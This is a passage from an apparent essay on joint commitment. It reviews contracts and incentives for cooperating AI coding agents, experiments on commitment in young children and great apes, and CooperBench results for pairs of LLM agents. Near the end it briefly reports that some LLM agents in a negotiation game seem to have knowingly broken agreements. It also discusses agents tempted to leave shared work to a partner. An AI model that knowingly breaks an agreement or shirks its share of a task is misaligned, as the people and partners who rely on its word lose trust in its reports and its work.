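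Longer contracts are not an easy solution. When Yan and colleagues let their agents choose more of the terms, such as whom a contract would cover and for how long, the agents did worse. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts to work poorly where the parties cannot foresee every outcome. The parties could instead agree to act in the spirit of the project, but then someone has to judge whether B has done so, and B has to care about more than the contract's wording.

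An agent that is jointly committed in Gilbert's sense, or shares an intention in Bratman's, has the whole file format as its aim, so it would have a reason to fill the gaps itself. Incentives could give it a similar reason if both companies were paid for the finished result, much as points contracts reward a player when its partner reaches the goal. But if both companies share the payment no matter who does the work, each agent may again be tempted to leave it to the other.

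### Whether a contract is already a joint commitment

Gilbert could object that enforceable agreements are no alternative to joint commitment, because on her account any agreement is a joint commitment to endorse a plan. The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments fit her description fairly well. Each agent indicates whether it accepts a proposed contract, which takes effect only if all of them accept. If this counts as openly expressing readiness, the experiments show how well joint commitments work when someone enforces them.

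Someone who holds the incentives view can accept that signing creates a joint commitment and still deny that the commitment explains the cooperation. With a transfer of 3, writing is the better choice for B even if B does not think it owes A anything, because a program will collect the money either way. Gilbert explains what an agreement is, so she need not claim that B writes because it feels bound.

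The contract may also commit the agents to less than it seems to. It sets a price for dropping out but doesn't forbid it, so if B drops its half and its company pays the 3 units, A has no complaint under the contract. If the two agents had jointly committed to adding the format, A could still object after receiving the money. So even if every contract is a joint commitment, this one commits the agents only to a scheme of payments, not to doing the work together.

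Mediators offer a clearer case of cooperation without joint commitment. In the experiments, agents voted on which mediator to use, and Gilbert could count the vote as an agreement. But if the platform supplies the mediator and publishes its rule, each company can delegate because this serves its own interests, without proposing anything to the other or knowing what the other has chosen. Both halves still get written, but on Gilbert's account the agents have no joint commitment because they have not expressed any readiness to each other.

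Repeated interaction can also sustain cooperation without an agreement. Skyrms quotes Hume's remark that two men rowing a boat coordinate "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Hume does call this "an agreement or convention", and Gilbert might say that the rowers express their readiness for joint commitment by pulling on the oars. That reply is less plausible for two programs that have each learned, only from the other's record, that they gain nothing by dropping out.

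Automatic enforcement still depends on whoever runs the program that holds the money or makes the moves. If A's company relies on the platform to enforce the contract, it needs assurance that the platform will not side with B. A second contract could provide that assurance, but it would need an enforcer too. The final enforcer could be people who have committed themselves to running the platform fairly, or a platform that enforces contracts fairly because it would otherwise lose its customers. The theory of repeated games does not rule out the second possibility, so enforcement does not have to rest on a joint commitment, even if it often does in practice.

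Mediators and repetition secure cooperation in the sense of mutual benefit without any agreement. Both companies get a program that opens and saves the new files, but A and B need not intend to produce it together, just as two drivers who follow the same navigation system need not intend to keep traffic moving. The incentives alone are not evidence that either agent aims at the joint result. To test for that aim, an experimenter would have to remove the penalty partway through the job, tell both agents, and see whether B still finishes its half.

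## What experiments with young children show

In a version of this test, psychologists gave two children a task, let one have her reward early, and watched whether she kept working until the other had hers. Children already play collaborative games in their second year, so researchers can see which markers appear later and at what age.

Much of this research comes from Michael Tomasello and his collaborators, who argue that children begin to treat joint commitments as binding at about age three. John Michael and other critics think three-year-olds may be responding to something simpler.

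### Tomasello's account

In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) suggests that early humans at some point had to find food together or starve. They could also choose their partners, which gave good collaborators an advantage. In his view, humans evolved shared intentionality in response. At first, partners formed a joint goal and each took a role in reaching it. Later, shared intentionality extended to cultural groups, whose members hold even strangers to common conventions and norms.

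People who work with a partner pass up other opportunities, and the partner may be tempted away. If one says "Want to do this?" and the other says "Sure", they make a joint commitment, and each may afterwards rebuke the other for neglecting their role or taking an unfair share of the results. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, add that the partners risk their reputations as cooperators, since each accepts in advance that the other may protest. Tomasello takes this idea of obligation from Gilbert, but he uses it to explain how human cooperation evolved and how children acquire it. He could be right about that even if Bratman is right that people can act together without owing each other anything.

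*Effects of “We”-framing and partner number* (Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello, 2024) says that two-year-olds collaborate without commitment, and that a "normative turn" follows at around three, when children can think of themselves as part of a group and feel obliged to it. As evidence of commitment, Tomasello looks for protest, apology, guilt, asking permission, taking leave, and persistence until both partners reach the goal. He treats trying to re-engage a partner as evidence only of a joint goal, which children may have before they can make commitments.

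### Working on after one's own reward

In *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) had 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, work in pairs on an apparatus. One child in each pair got her reward early, and her partner could get a reward only if the first child kept cooperating without getting anything more herself. The older children eagerly helped their unlucky partners, and the younger ones did not. A second study confirmed that the younger children understood how the task worked.

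The older children helped less readily in a control condition where they had not been collaborating, so general kindness does not fully explain the result. The reward does not explain it either, since the lucky child already had it. But working together may simply make children fonder of each other, or keener to see the job finished. Kachel and colleagues note that the children had made no explicit commitment or promise, so any obligation they felt came from working together.

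In a 2017 study that Kachel and colleagues summarise, three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task for longer if they had explicitly agreed with an adult to do it.

Three-year-olds are less reliable at keeping agreements when nobody is watching. Winter and Tomasello, in *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, asked 160 children aged three and five how they wanted to play a game, then introduced them to peers who wanted to play it differently. The experimenter either got the children to agree explicitly to the peers' way or shrugged and moved on. The children then played alone and unobserved. Only the five-year-olds stuck to what they had agreed. A three-year-old who keeps an agreement in front of her partner may therefore be responding to the partner's presence as much as to the agreement.

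### When a partner stops, and when the child wants to leave

In 2009, Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello compared children who had agreed to play with an adult ("Let's play", "Okay") with children whose game the adult had joined unasked. The adult stopped playing partway through. According to Kachel and colleagues, three-year-olds waited longer and tried harder to re-engage the adult if they had agreed to play together. The agreement made no such difference for two-year-olds.

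In a second experiment in the same study, children were playing with one adult when another tried to entice them away with a more attractive game. According to the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, both three- and four-year-olds were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving if they had made a commitment. They looked at the first adult or handed over a tool, and some apologised. Tomasello says that asking permission is one of the things children do when they need to break a commitment, but Kachel and colleagues say it is unclear whether any child in this experiment asked for it. The children clearly took leave, which is closer to giving notice than to asking permission.

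*Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) covers a wider range of mishaps in two studies, each with 36 three-year-olds and a large, childlike puppet worked by an adult. In one condition, the puppet asked "Will you play with me?", the child agreed, and the two filled in a single puzzle together. In the other, they worked on separate puzzles. The puppet then stopped on the way to fetch some blocks because its cap had fallen off. It also knocked over a puzzle board, took puzzle pieces against the rules and refused to tidy up.

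| What the child did | Agreed to play together | Played alongside | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for the puppet or helped it when it stopped | 67% | 20% | Yes |
| Began repairing the damage before the experimenter noticed it | 44% | 0% | Yes |
| Tidied up all the blocks, including the puppet's | 86% | 58% | Yes |
| Did not tell on the puppet for cheating | 72% | 67% | No |
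| Gave the puppet roughly half the reward stickers, or more | 69% | 56% | No |

The first two rows come from one study, and the other rows combine both studies. The differences in tidying were not significant in either study alone. Over the whole time allowed for repairing the damage, 56% of the children who had agreed to play together helped, compared with 28% of the others, but this difference was not significant either.

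These results fit the idea that three-year-olds support a partner they have committed to, at least in getting the work done. They are weaker evidence that the agreement itself caused this support, because the children who agreed to play together also then played together. A child who rushed to pick up the board may have been rescuing her own puzzle, as Gräfenhain and colleagues acknowledge. The puppet's presence may have affected how many stickers children kept. In the first study, it sat nearby, and children who had played with it kept an average of 4.1 of the seven stickers, not significantly more than half. In the second, it stood across the room with its back turned, and those who had played with it kept 5.4 of nine, significantly more than half.

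### Defection, ignorance and accident

Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, tested whether young children react differently when a partner defects than when something merely goes wrong. They had 72 pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game together, which was then interrupted in one of three ways. According to a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, the researchers had trained one child in each pair beforehand. In one condition, that child left the game to collect a reward of her own. In another, she operated the toy badly, as if she did not know how it worked. In the third, the toy broke.

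The other children protested when their partner defected, often in normative language such as "No, you can't do it like that!" They also became upset and later told on her. If the partner seemed not to know how to play, they taught her, and if the toy broke, they blamed the toy.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues, who study human–robot interaction, distinguish descriptive expectations from normative ones. If a friend who always orders a beer asks for water, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint, because your expectation was descriptive. If your friend refuses to give up a seat to an older person, you may feel entitled to object, because your expectation was normative. All three interruptions spoiled the game and contradicted the child's prediction of what would happen next, but the children rebuked their partners only for defecting, so they seem to have had a normative expectation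 of them.

However, every pair had agreed to play, so the experiment could not show that the expectation came from the agreement. The 2017 study of promises provides better evidence on this point. Three- and five-year-olds protested in normative language if a partner broke a promise, but not if the partner had made no promise.

Three-year-olds seem to pay less attention to how good a partner's reason for leaving is. In *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi et al., 2023), 60 three-year-olds played repeatedly with a partner without any verbal agreement. The partner then left on purpose, for either a selfish or a moral reason, and the children's reactions did not differ. This result is compatible with Gilbert's account, on which even an excellent reason for leaving does not cancel a commitment. But adults would usually be more forgiving of someone who left to help a person in need. Whichever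 reason the partner had, some children released them without being asked, which suggests they had some idea that a partner can be released from a commitment.

### Commitments that nobody stated

In *3- and 5-year-old children's adherence to explicit and implicit joint commitments*, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) had 192 children play in pairs of the same age, either three or five, and offered one child in each pair individual rewards for dropping out of the game. Some pairs had made an explicit joint commitment. Others had made no explicit commitment, but both children knew that each depended on the other. The remaining pairs were only playing in parallel.

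Five-year-olds resisted the bribes more often after an explicit or implicit commitment than in parallel play, where there was no commitment. Three-year-olds resisted more often after an explicit commitment than in parallel play, and their reactions to an implicit one fell in between. The evidence that children honour unstated commitments is therefore clear at five but doubtful at three. This is hard to reconcile with Hamann and colleagues' finding that three-and-a-half-year-olds kept working for a partner without any explicit agreement. But those children gave up only some time and effort, whereas a child who refuses a bribe gives up a reward.

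People can express readiness without words. Vasil and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that "communicative looks" strengthen children's commitment. This is relevant to Kopec and Miller's shoppers, who exchange glances as they run for the ingredients. If children respond differently to a look meant for them than to a look that only gathers information, Gilbert has some basis for saying that only some glances express readiness.

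### Asking permission and giving notice

Kachel and colleagues tested whether children think, as Gilbert does, that a partner needs the other's agreement to leave. The study involved 144 children from a medium-sized German city, 72 aged about three and a half and 72 aged about five and a half.

Each child worked with a puppet to get beads out of an apparatus and into a collector. Three large cylinders held ten beads each, but one player had to push the cylinder up while the other took the beads. Ten small cylinders held one bead each, and a child could empty them alone. The child and the puppet agreed to play together, with an "Okay" and a high five, and the experimenter had them confirm this before she left the room. Then, as the child held up a large cylinder and waited, the puppet did one of three things:

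- It walked out without a word.
- It said that it had forgotten something and had to go.
- It gave the same reason, asked whether that was okay, and left once the child had agreed.

The child could then collect the beads from the small cylinders. Afterwards the experimenter asked whether she should scold the puppet and whether it deserved a bracelet made from the beads. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the younger children and the second is for the older children.

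| How the puppet left | Child protested | Child wanted it scolded | Child said it deserved a bracelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 83%, 42% | 50%, 75% | 67%, 46% |
| After giving notice | 38%, 17% | 67%, 58% | 75%, 50% |
| After asking, with the child's agreement | 8%, 8% | 25%, 17% | 92%, 79% |

While the puppet was leaving, children protested much less if it told them it was going than if it said nothing, though still more than if it asked to leave. Later, telling them seemed to make little difference. Children who had only been told waited about as long for the puppet to come back as those it had left in silence, and were about as ready to see it scolded. Kachel and colleagues say they do not know why the lack of a request mattered more over time. How the puppet left had no significant effect on how many beads the children gave it, whether they told on it, or whether they wanted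 to play with it again.

This finding is compatible with Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's surveys of adults, although it seems at first to support Gilbert more than they do. The adults expected a request for permission mainly after an explicit promise, and the children had made an explicit agreement with the puppet and then confirmed it. Neither set of results shows whether people need permission to leave an activity they joined without an explicit agreement.

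The comparison between telling and asking also has a flaw. A child who has just said "okay" has little reason to protest a moment later. When six children refused to let the puppet go, the researchers stopped the procedure and left them out of the analysis. Those refusals could have shown whether asking was a real request or just a polite way of giving notice.

The study also had no comparison group of children who had merely been playing near the puppet, so some of the children may have been objecting to its rudeness. Only two of the protests used normative language. The rest were remarks such as "But I can't do it alone", which a child might make to anyone whose help she needed.

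Children may not show these markers at age three everywhere. The 2013 and 2018 studies also took place in medium-sized German cities, and most families in Vasil and colleagues' American sample were white and had household incomes above $70,000. Indian and British adults differ over whether a casual interaction creates an obligation to persist, so children who grow up with different expectations might show the markers earlier or later.

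### A sense of commitment without the concept

Michael and Székely, in *The Developmental Origins of Commitment*, doubt that three-year-olds understand joint obligation at all. In what they call the strict sense, a commitment exists when one person has assured another that they will do something, and the other has acknowledged this under common knowledge. A child who grasped this concept would need some idea of obligation and common knowledge. They think young children instead have a simpler "sense of commitment", which depends on two features of a situation:

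1. One agent wants some outcome or is working towards it.
2. A second agent's contribution is crucial to bringing it about.

The first agent has a sense that the second is committed to the extent that these two facts lead it to expect the second's contribution. The second has a sense of being committed to the extent that it is motivated by the belief that the first expects this contribution. Neither has to have agreed to anything. For example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog bounds over, ready to play fetch. Sam didn't intend to play, but he may now feel that he ought to.

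In the running example, A would have a sense that B is committed if A expected B to write the saving code because A's own half is useless without it. B would have a sense of being committed if it kept writing because it knew A was counting on the code. Adults often feel committed in this way. Michael and Székely describe Roger, a volunteer at a retirement community who knows that a resident would be delighted if he came to her birthday party. He has made no promise, but he may feel he has to go and help. The strict concept does not explain this feeling or determine how many hours he should spend parking cars in the sun once he is there. Bonalumi and colleagues also cite findings that people infer commitments from repeated joint activity and mutual dependence.

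Their strongest evidence against Tomasello's reading comes from the 2009 study itself. With or without an agreement, two-year-olds protested when the adult stopped playing, as much as three-year-olds did after an agreement. This suggests that children start out feeling entitled to everyone's help, rather than acquiring a sense of entitlement at three, and gradually learn that without an agreement they are often not entitled to it.

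An older experiment, by Mant and Perner in 1988, supports the same conclusion. They told children aged five to ten a story in which Peter does not turn up at the swimming pool, leaving Fiona alone and disappointed. The two had agreed to meet in only one of the story's two versions. Only the oldest children, who averaged nine and a half, judged Peter naughtier if he had agreed. Of 46 six-year-olds, 22 called him naughty in both versions, as if Fiona's disappointment were enough to make him guilty.

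Vasil and colleagues attribute the gap between ages three and nine to method, because the older studies asked children to judge characters in stories and the newer ones watched what children did. This explanation is plausible, since children may act on a distinction long before they can apply it to characters in a story. But it also supports Michael and Székely's claim that children can respond to commitments in practice before they have the concept.

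Vasil and colleagues' own experiment had a surprising result, given Tomasello's account. In it, 48 two-year-olds and 48 three-year-olds played a dull game over video with one or three puppets. The puppets talked about what "we" were doing or about what "you" were doing. After every second round, an adult invited the child to come and play a better game. The researchers predicted that hearing "we" would make three-year-olds stay with their partners longer but would not affect two-year-olds.

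Three-year-olds left at the first invitation in 74 of 88 trials, whatever the puppets had said. Two-year-olds left at the first invitation in 57 of 85, and they seemed to stay longer after hearing "we", especially with three puppets. The evidence for this effect is thin. The researchers put the probability that "we" made two-year-olds stay longer at about 94%, but another of their analyses favoured, by four to one, a model in which the wording made no difference. The results also depended on leaving out five trials in which children never left.

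Two-year-olds may have a minimal sense of commitment of the kind Michael proposes, an explanation that Vasil and colleagues consider. The set-up may have given the three-year-olds little reason to feel bound. The adult had told them at the start to come back "whenever", and if they accepted an invitation, the puppets said "Okay, let's go!" and came along. By the second game, three-year-olds left at the first invitation in 44 of 46 trials, perhaps because they had learned that nobody minded.

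Most of the other results also fit the minimal account. An explicit agreement makes a partner's expectations clearer, so it should strengthen the sense of commitment even in a child who does not know that agreements create obligations. In the bead experiment, children who were told that the puppet was leaving still waited for it, so they may still have expected its help, whereas those who had said "okay" no longer did. The account also fits fairly well with the three-year-olds who ignored their agreement when left alone, if they were not thinking about anyone's expectations at the time.

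Michael and Székely's definition explains less well why the three-year-olds protested only when a partner defected selfishly. Each child wanted to finish the game and needed her partner, whether the partner was selfish or ignorant, so the definition alone does not predict that she would rebuke a selfish partner and teach an ignorant one. Michael and Székely could add that children learn early which failures a rebuke can correct, but that explanation relies on something beyond expectation and need.

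The account also cannot replace Gilbert's or Bratman's, because it describes when people feel committed, not when they are committed. A freeloader may need someone's help and confidently expect it without having any claim to it. Michael and Székely disagree with Tomasello about what three-year-olds understand, but they agree that children eventually acquire the strict concept.

### Toddlers who cooperate before they show the markers

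By 18 months, children can solve problems that require two people to act at once, such as pulling opposite ends of a tube to get the stickers inside (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, *The Sense of Commitment*, 2016). Children of that age also try to re-engage an adult who stops playing. *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012) tested whether children do this only because they need the adult's help. Children aged 21 and 27 months played games with an adult whose help they needed in some cases but not in others. Tomasello reports that the children tried to bring the adult back even when they could have played alone in much the same way, which suggests that they wanted a partner as well as a result.

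If these toddlers were acting together with the adults, people can take part in joint action before they understand joint commitment. This counts against Gilbert's claim that people who share an intention understand that they owe it to each other to do their parts. She could reply that the toddlers did not share an intention in her sense. But then her theory would not explain how toddlers cooperate, and whatever does explain it might also explain some cooperation between adults.

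The experiments with toddlers do not clearly support Bratman's account either. He requires each partner to have intentions about the other's intentions, and common knowledge as well, which is a lot to expect of 18-month-olds. Michael and Székely note that many theorists want a simpler notion of joint action for young children. Bratman can allow for one, but then the experiments are evidence for that notion rather than his own.

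Joint commitment may add more to cooperation than the toddlers' games suggest. Commitments matter most when one partner has a better offer, but in those games the adult stopped, and the child had every reason to want the game to continue. Vasil and colleagues gave two-year-olds a better offer, and in all but five trials the children eventually took it.

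## Whether great apes hold each other to joint activities

Two-year-olds cooperate before they clearly show a sense of commitment, but they acquire one later. Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, groom and play together throughout their lives, and researchers disagree about whether they ever feel bound to a partner. Tomasello thinks only humans do. Others have seen apes resume grooming and play after an interruption, and credit them with at least a simple form of joint commitment. If these researchers are right, joint commitment can exist without language and may be older than our species.

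### When a partner stops or gets paid early

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, gave the same four tasks to 32 children, aged 18 or 24 months, and to three young human-raised chimpanzees. In one task, one player had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other took out a toy. In another, the players bounced a block on a trampoline that collapsed unless both held the rim. The partner was always an adult human, who stopped partway through and only looked at the child or chimpanzee for 15 seconds.

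Every child tried at least once to get the adult going again, for example by pointing, speaking or pushing the apparatus towards him, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees took no interest in the two games that offered no prize, and according to Tomasello they ignored the idle partner and tried to reach the goal alone. The children did not always try to re-engage the adult, however. Warneken and colleagues report that 24-month-olds spent most of the interruption doing so in an average of 38% of cases, and 18-month-olds in 22%. Otherwise, they waited, tried the task alone or wandered off. With only three chimpanzees, it is hard to tell whether the difference is between species or between individuals.

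A second experiment tested whether chimpanzees would keep working for a partner after getting their own reward. Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave pairs a pulling task in which one chimpanzee received food and the other then needed its help. In one condition, the two had already begun working together, while in the other, the rewarded chimpanzee had received its food without working for it. If working together creates a commitment, chimpanzees should help more in the first condition.

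Tomasello says that in almost every instance the chimpanzee that got its reward first took it and left, whereas children in a similar experiment kept working until their partner got a reward too. Greenberg and colleagues, however, report that chimpanzees often helped a partner get food without being asked. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but the overall rate of helping matters less than whether chimpanzees help a collaborator more than they help others. *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (Melis, Warneken and colleagues, 2010) also reports that chimpanzees sometimes help when they have nothing immediate to gain, so helping alone is not evidence of commitment. Extra help for a collaborator would be, but nothing in Tomasello's account suggests that the chimpanzees gave it.

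### Bonobos that go back to grooming

The first evidence on the other side came from observations. Emilie Genty and colleagues recorded one case, which Tomasello retells, where two captive bonobos stopped grooming to investigate a noise. Afterwards they exchanged looks and gestures and went back to grooming the same parts of the body in the same roles.

In *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020) staged interruptions of this kind with 15 bonobos at a French zoo. Sometimes a keeper called one of two grooming partners by name and gave it a treat. At other times the keeper noisily opened and shut the door the whole group usually used to go in for its evening meal. Pairs resumed grooming each other 80% of the time after the call and 83% after the door noise. Bonobos that had been grooming themselves or playing alone resumed only 50% and 66% of the time.

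Several details suggest that the pairs were resuming the same activity rather than starting a new one. They resumed after about a minute and a half on average, nearly always in the same place, and rarely interacted with anyone else in between. In 40% of cases they groomed the same part of the body as before. The bonobo that had been doing the grooming was more likely to restart it than the one receiving it, so the pleasure of being groomed doesn't explain the result either.

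The researchers also looked for something like politeness. People who interrupt a conversation tend to say "Sorry, I'll be right back", and they take more care over this with strangers and superiors. Bonobos that broke off grooming likewise signalled more to partners who outranked them or were less closely bonded to them. When they returned, they signalled more if the keeper had called them individually, as if they were responsible for the delay.

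Other results went against the predictions. Bonobos signalled less when the keeper called them away than when the door noise interrupted everyone, perhaps because the prospect of a meal excited the whole group. After an interruption, higher-ranking bonobos signalled more than lower-ranking ones, the reverse of the pattern in human politeness. Heesen and colleagues suggest that a dominant bonobo has to show a nervous subordinate that it means no harm. That explanation is reasonable, but rank effects give little support to a theory that could explain more signalling by either partner.

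### Interruptions that nobody staged

*Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in four zoos. In nearly 1,300 hours of observation, the researchers recorded 1,180 bouts of grooming and play and 2,704 interruptions. They focused mainly on the 1,052 interruptions with an outside cause, because when an ape stopped on its own, they could not tell whether it was taking a break or had finished.

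Partners resumed play or grooming after an interruption 71% of the time on average, and chimpanzees did so almost as often as bonobos. They usually went back to the same kind of play or groomed the same region of the body. But a pause of only three seconds counted as an interruption, and in most cases where the apes resumed, neither had moved away. An ape that looks up at an aeroplane and then carries on grooming the animal beside it may not be acting on a commitment to its partner.

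The researchers had expected apes to resume more often with partners of very different rank and with partners they were less close to, but neither rank nor closeness made a difference. The cause of the interruption seems to have mattered much more. Apes resumed after 86% of interruptions by noises or movements elsewhere in the zoo, but only 28% of the time when food appeared. This would be expected if they resumed when they had nothing better to do, but it could also be that eating took longer than the two minutes the researchers usually allowed for a resumption.

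*Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2021) examines how apes begin and end joint activities. People greet each other before they start and say something like "I really have to go" before they leave. The paper calls such exchanges joint commitment as a "process", and the resulting sense of obligation the "product". It reports similar exchanges in apes. In one, a bonobo called Kelele approached another, Diwani, and the two traded looks and gestures for 40 seconds before Kelele began to groom Diwani's outstretched arm.

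| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at each other or signalled before starting | 90% | 69% |
| Looked or signalled before parting | 92% | 86% |
| Both partners took part in a mutual exchange, among partings with a look or signal | 51% | 39% |

Bonobos kept these exchanges shorter with close companions, as people do with friends, but closeness made no difference among chimpanzees. The effects of rank were unclear in both species. The researchers think the pattern more likely reflects greater alertness around less familiar or higher-ranking animals than concern for a partner's feelings.

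A parting counted even if only one ape glanced at the other before leaving. Such a glance is at most notice that the ape is about to leave. To find anything like the permission that Gilbert's account requires, researchers would have to record what happens when one ape tries to leave and the other wants it to stay.

### Tug-of-war with a human

The three chimpanzees that Warneken and colleagues tested were between 33 and 51 months old. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, wondered whether those chimpanzees had been too young and the tasks too complicated. The researchers played tug-of-war with 23 apes, using a garden hose. The game is "triadic" because it involves two players and an object. An adult ape is much stronger than a person, so it had to hold back to keep the game going. The human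 player then dropped the hose and stood still, either facing the ape or with their back turned. The researchers counted it as an attempt to re-engage if the ape handed back the hose, jerked it through the mesh or gestured at the human.

| Group | Tried to re-engage at the first interruption | Interruptions with an attempt, over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Adult bonobos | 9 of 13 | 29 of 52 |
| Adult chimpanzees | 3 of 5 | 43 of 58 |
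| Infant bonobos | 0 of 5 | 10 of 29 |

Adult apes therefore do what the young chimpanzees in 2006 did not. Age may explain the difference, but so could the simpler game or differences between individuals, because this study had no infant chimpanzees. The infant bonobos mostly touched the human and rarely used the hose. That human was usually their surrogate mother, so they may have feared she was abandoning them.

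The researchers call re-engagement a necessary but not sufficient condition for joint commitment. An ape might re-engage a human only because it enjoys the game and knows the game needs a second player. Apes might also signal to any human nearby, so the researchers recommend measuring how often apes signal when no game has come before. They also recommend comparing apes that play with a human to apes that merely play alongside one.

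Tomasello describes an earlier study in which bonobos tried to re-engage humans who stopped playing with an object. When two bonobos had the object, each preferred to play with it alone, and neither tried to re-engage the other. Having a human partner may therefore have helped the apes. Defenders of ape commitment often object that experiments with human partners and human toys are artificial. That artificiality explains some failures, such as the chimpanzees' lack of interest in the trampoline, but it cannot explain why apes sometimes do better with people than with each other.

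### A preference or a commitment

Tomasello accepts that apes return to their partners but denies that this is evidence of commitment. He argues that researchers usually diagnose commitment when a partner sacrifices something to keep the collaboration going, whereas bonobos may simply like grooming each other more than grooming themselves. Resumed grooming may therefore show "a preference not a commitment". He also points out that studies of children use a stricter comparison, in which all the children have a partner but only some have agreed to play together.

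The strongest reply is that the bonobos returned to the same partner, place and role, although other companions were available. A general liking for company would not explain this. A liking for that partner might explain it, but then apes should resume the activity more readily with close companions, and they did not. Still, an ape may want to finish grooming a particular partner without thinking that it owes this to anyone.

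The sceptics' best evidence also involves food. Heesen and colleagues note that bonobos stayed with their partner in only 3% of trials in the grooming experiment, whereas three-year-olds resist a personal reward in about 70 to 80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bonobos, because they could collect a treat and come back, and they usually did. Their partner then had little more than a short wait, as when a person interrupts a conversation to answer the door.

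In a fairer test, an ape would have to give something up to stay, and its partner would lose out if it left. Suppose two chimpanzees work together for food, one gets its share first, and better food then appears in the next room for a few seconds. If the first chimpanzee leaves, its partner gets nothing. In a comparison condition, the same two animals first complete a different task together, so that they are equally used to each other, and one then gets free food before its partner needs help. An ape that only wants the better food should leave in both conditions. One that is generous or fond of its partner should stay about equally often in both. If it stays more often when a joint task is unfinished, the joint task itself seems to be the reason.

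Researchers could run a gentler version with grooming. About three in ten chimpanzee interactions began without any exchange of looks or signals, as when a male called Roy walked up to another called Conan and started grooming him. If opening exchanges work like agreements, apes that began with one should be more likely to return to their partner after an interruption, and to turn down food to do so, than apes that began without one. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that apes exchange more signals when they are keener to groom.

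The sacrifice test can't settle whether apes have obligations in Gilbert's sense, because it measures how strongly an ape is moved to stay. Someone who abandons every partner for a snack can still have obligations to them. Whether apes hold each other to a joint activity depends at least as much on how the abandoned partner responds. In the 2020 experiment, Heesen and colleagues found no clear difference in how often the leaving and the waiting bonobo signalled when grooming stopped, but they could not determine what the signals meant. A better study would check whether an abandoned ape objects more when its partner leaves for food than when a keeper removes the partner. Three-year-olds make a similar distinction when they rebuke a selfish partner but not an ignorant one.

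### Cooperation that needs no commitment

Many animals cooperate in the sense that they act together and each benefits. Ants carry objects together, meerkats mob predators, and whales, hyenas and some fish hunt in groups. We can explain how ants carry a load together without supposing that they owe each other anything.

Chimpanzee hunting is a more demanding case. Monkeys are quick in the trees, so the hunters have to surround one, and Tomasello accepts that each takes account of what the others are doing and even intend. He doubts that they agree on a goal beforehand. He models the hunt on an experiment by Duguid and colleagues, which was based on the Stag Hunt. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. A door locked behind any chimpanzee that went for the bananas, so it could not return to its raisins. In almost every trial, one set off first, at some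 risk, and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, but they never called or gestured before leaving their raisins, whereas children in the same situation often did.

Following a leader in this way solves the problem without any promise or any preference for working together. Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011) report that chimpanzees would rather pursue goals alone (*Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*). Chimpanzees do work together when it benefits them, and they are good at judging when it does. In one experiment, they opened a door to let in a partner when they needed one, and chose the more effective of two candidates.

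It is less clear whether chimpanzees also act together in the philosophers' sense. When two chimpanzees needed different tools to get food and one held both, it usually passed its partner the right one. Bratman would expect partners to support each other's roles in this way. But a chimpanzee that wants food also has a selfish reason to equip its partner, and Bratman requires intentions about the partner's intentions, which handing over a tool doesn't establish. If philosophers accept a simpler notion of joint action for toddlers, these chimpanzees may qualify too. They would then be a second example of joint action without any clear sign of obligation.

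Chimpanzees cooperate less well when there are several equally good options and no leader to follow. In another experiment, two chimpanzees got food only if they chose the same box at about the same time. Pairs eventually settled on a box, but when the researchers swapped partners, the new pairs took just as long. Children adapted faster with each new partner, often by talking about which box to choose. Because both players wanted to match, signalling a choice without committing to it would have been enough for the chimpanzees too.

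## Whether LLM agents can make a shared plan and carry it out

Like the children in the box experiment, LLM agents can talk to a new partner, and in some tasks this helps them divide work and resources. But pairs of agents often do worse than a single agent given the same work, and some drop a plan soon after agreeing to it.

An agent fails in skill if it writes faulty code, loses track of what it agreed or does not find out what its partner has done. It fails in commitment if it knows what it agreed, is able to do it, and chooses to do something else. A better memory or a clearer view of the partner's work could fix a failure of skill, but an agent that knowingly breaks an agreement needs a reason to keep it. The evidence so far points mostly to failures of skill, although in a negotiation game some agents seem to have knowingly broken agreements.

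### Two agents working on one program

CooperBench, which Khatua and colleagues released in January 2026, tests whether two coding agents can do together what one can do alone. The promise about the "bypass check" came from one of its 652 tasks, which use 12 open-source libraries. The two features in each task are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that they are compatible. But the features usually require changes to the same stretch of code, and each agent sees only its own assignment and copy of the code. Software then combines the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

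The researchers also gave both features to a single agent, and ran the pairs again without messages.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report that agents using the two leading models had a 25% success rate when working together, about half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

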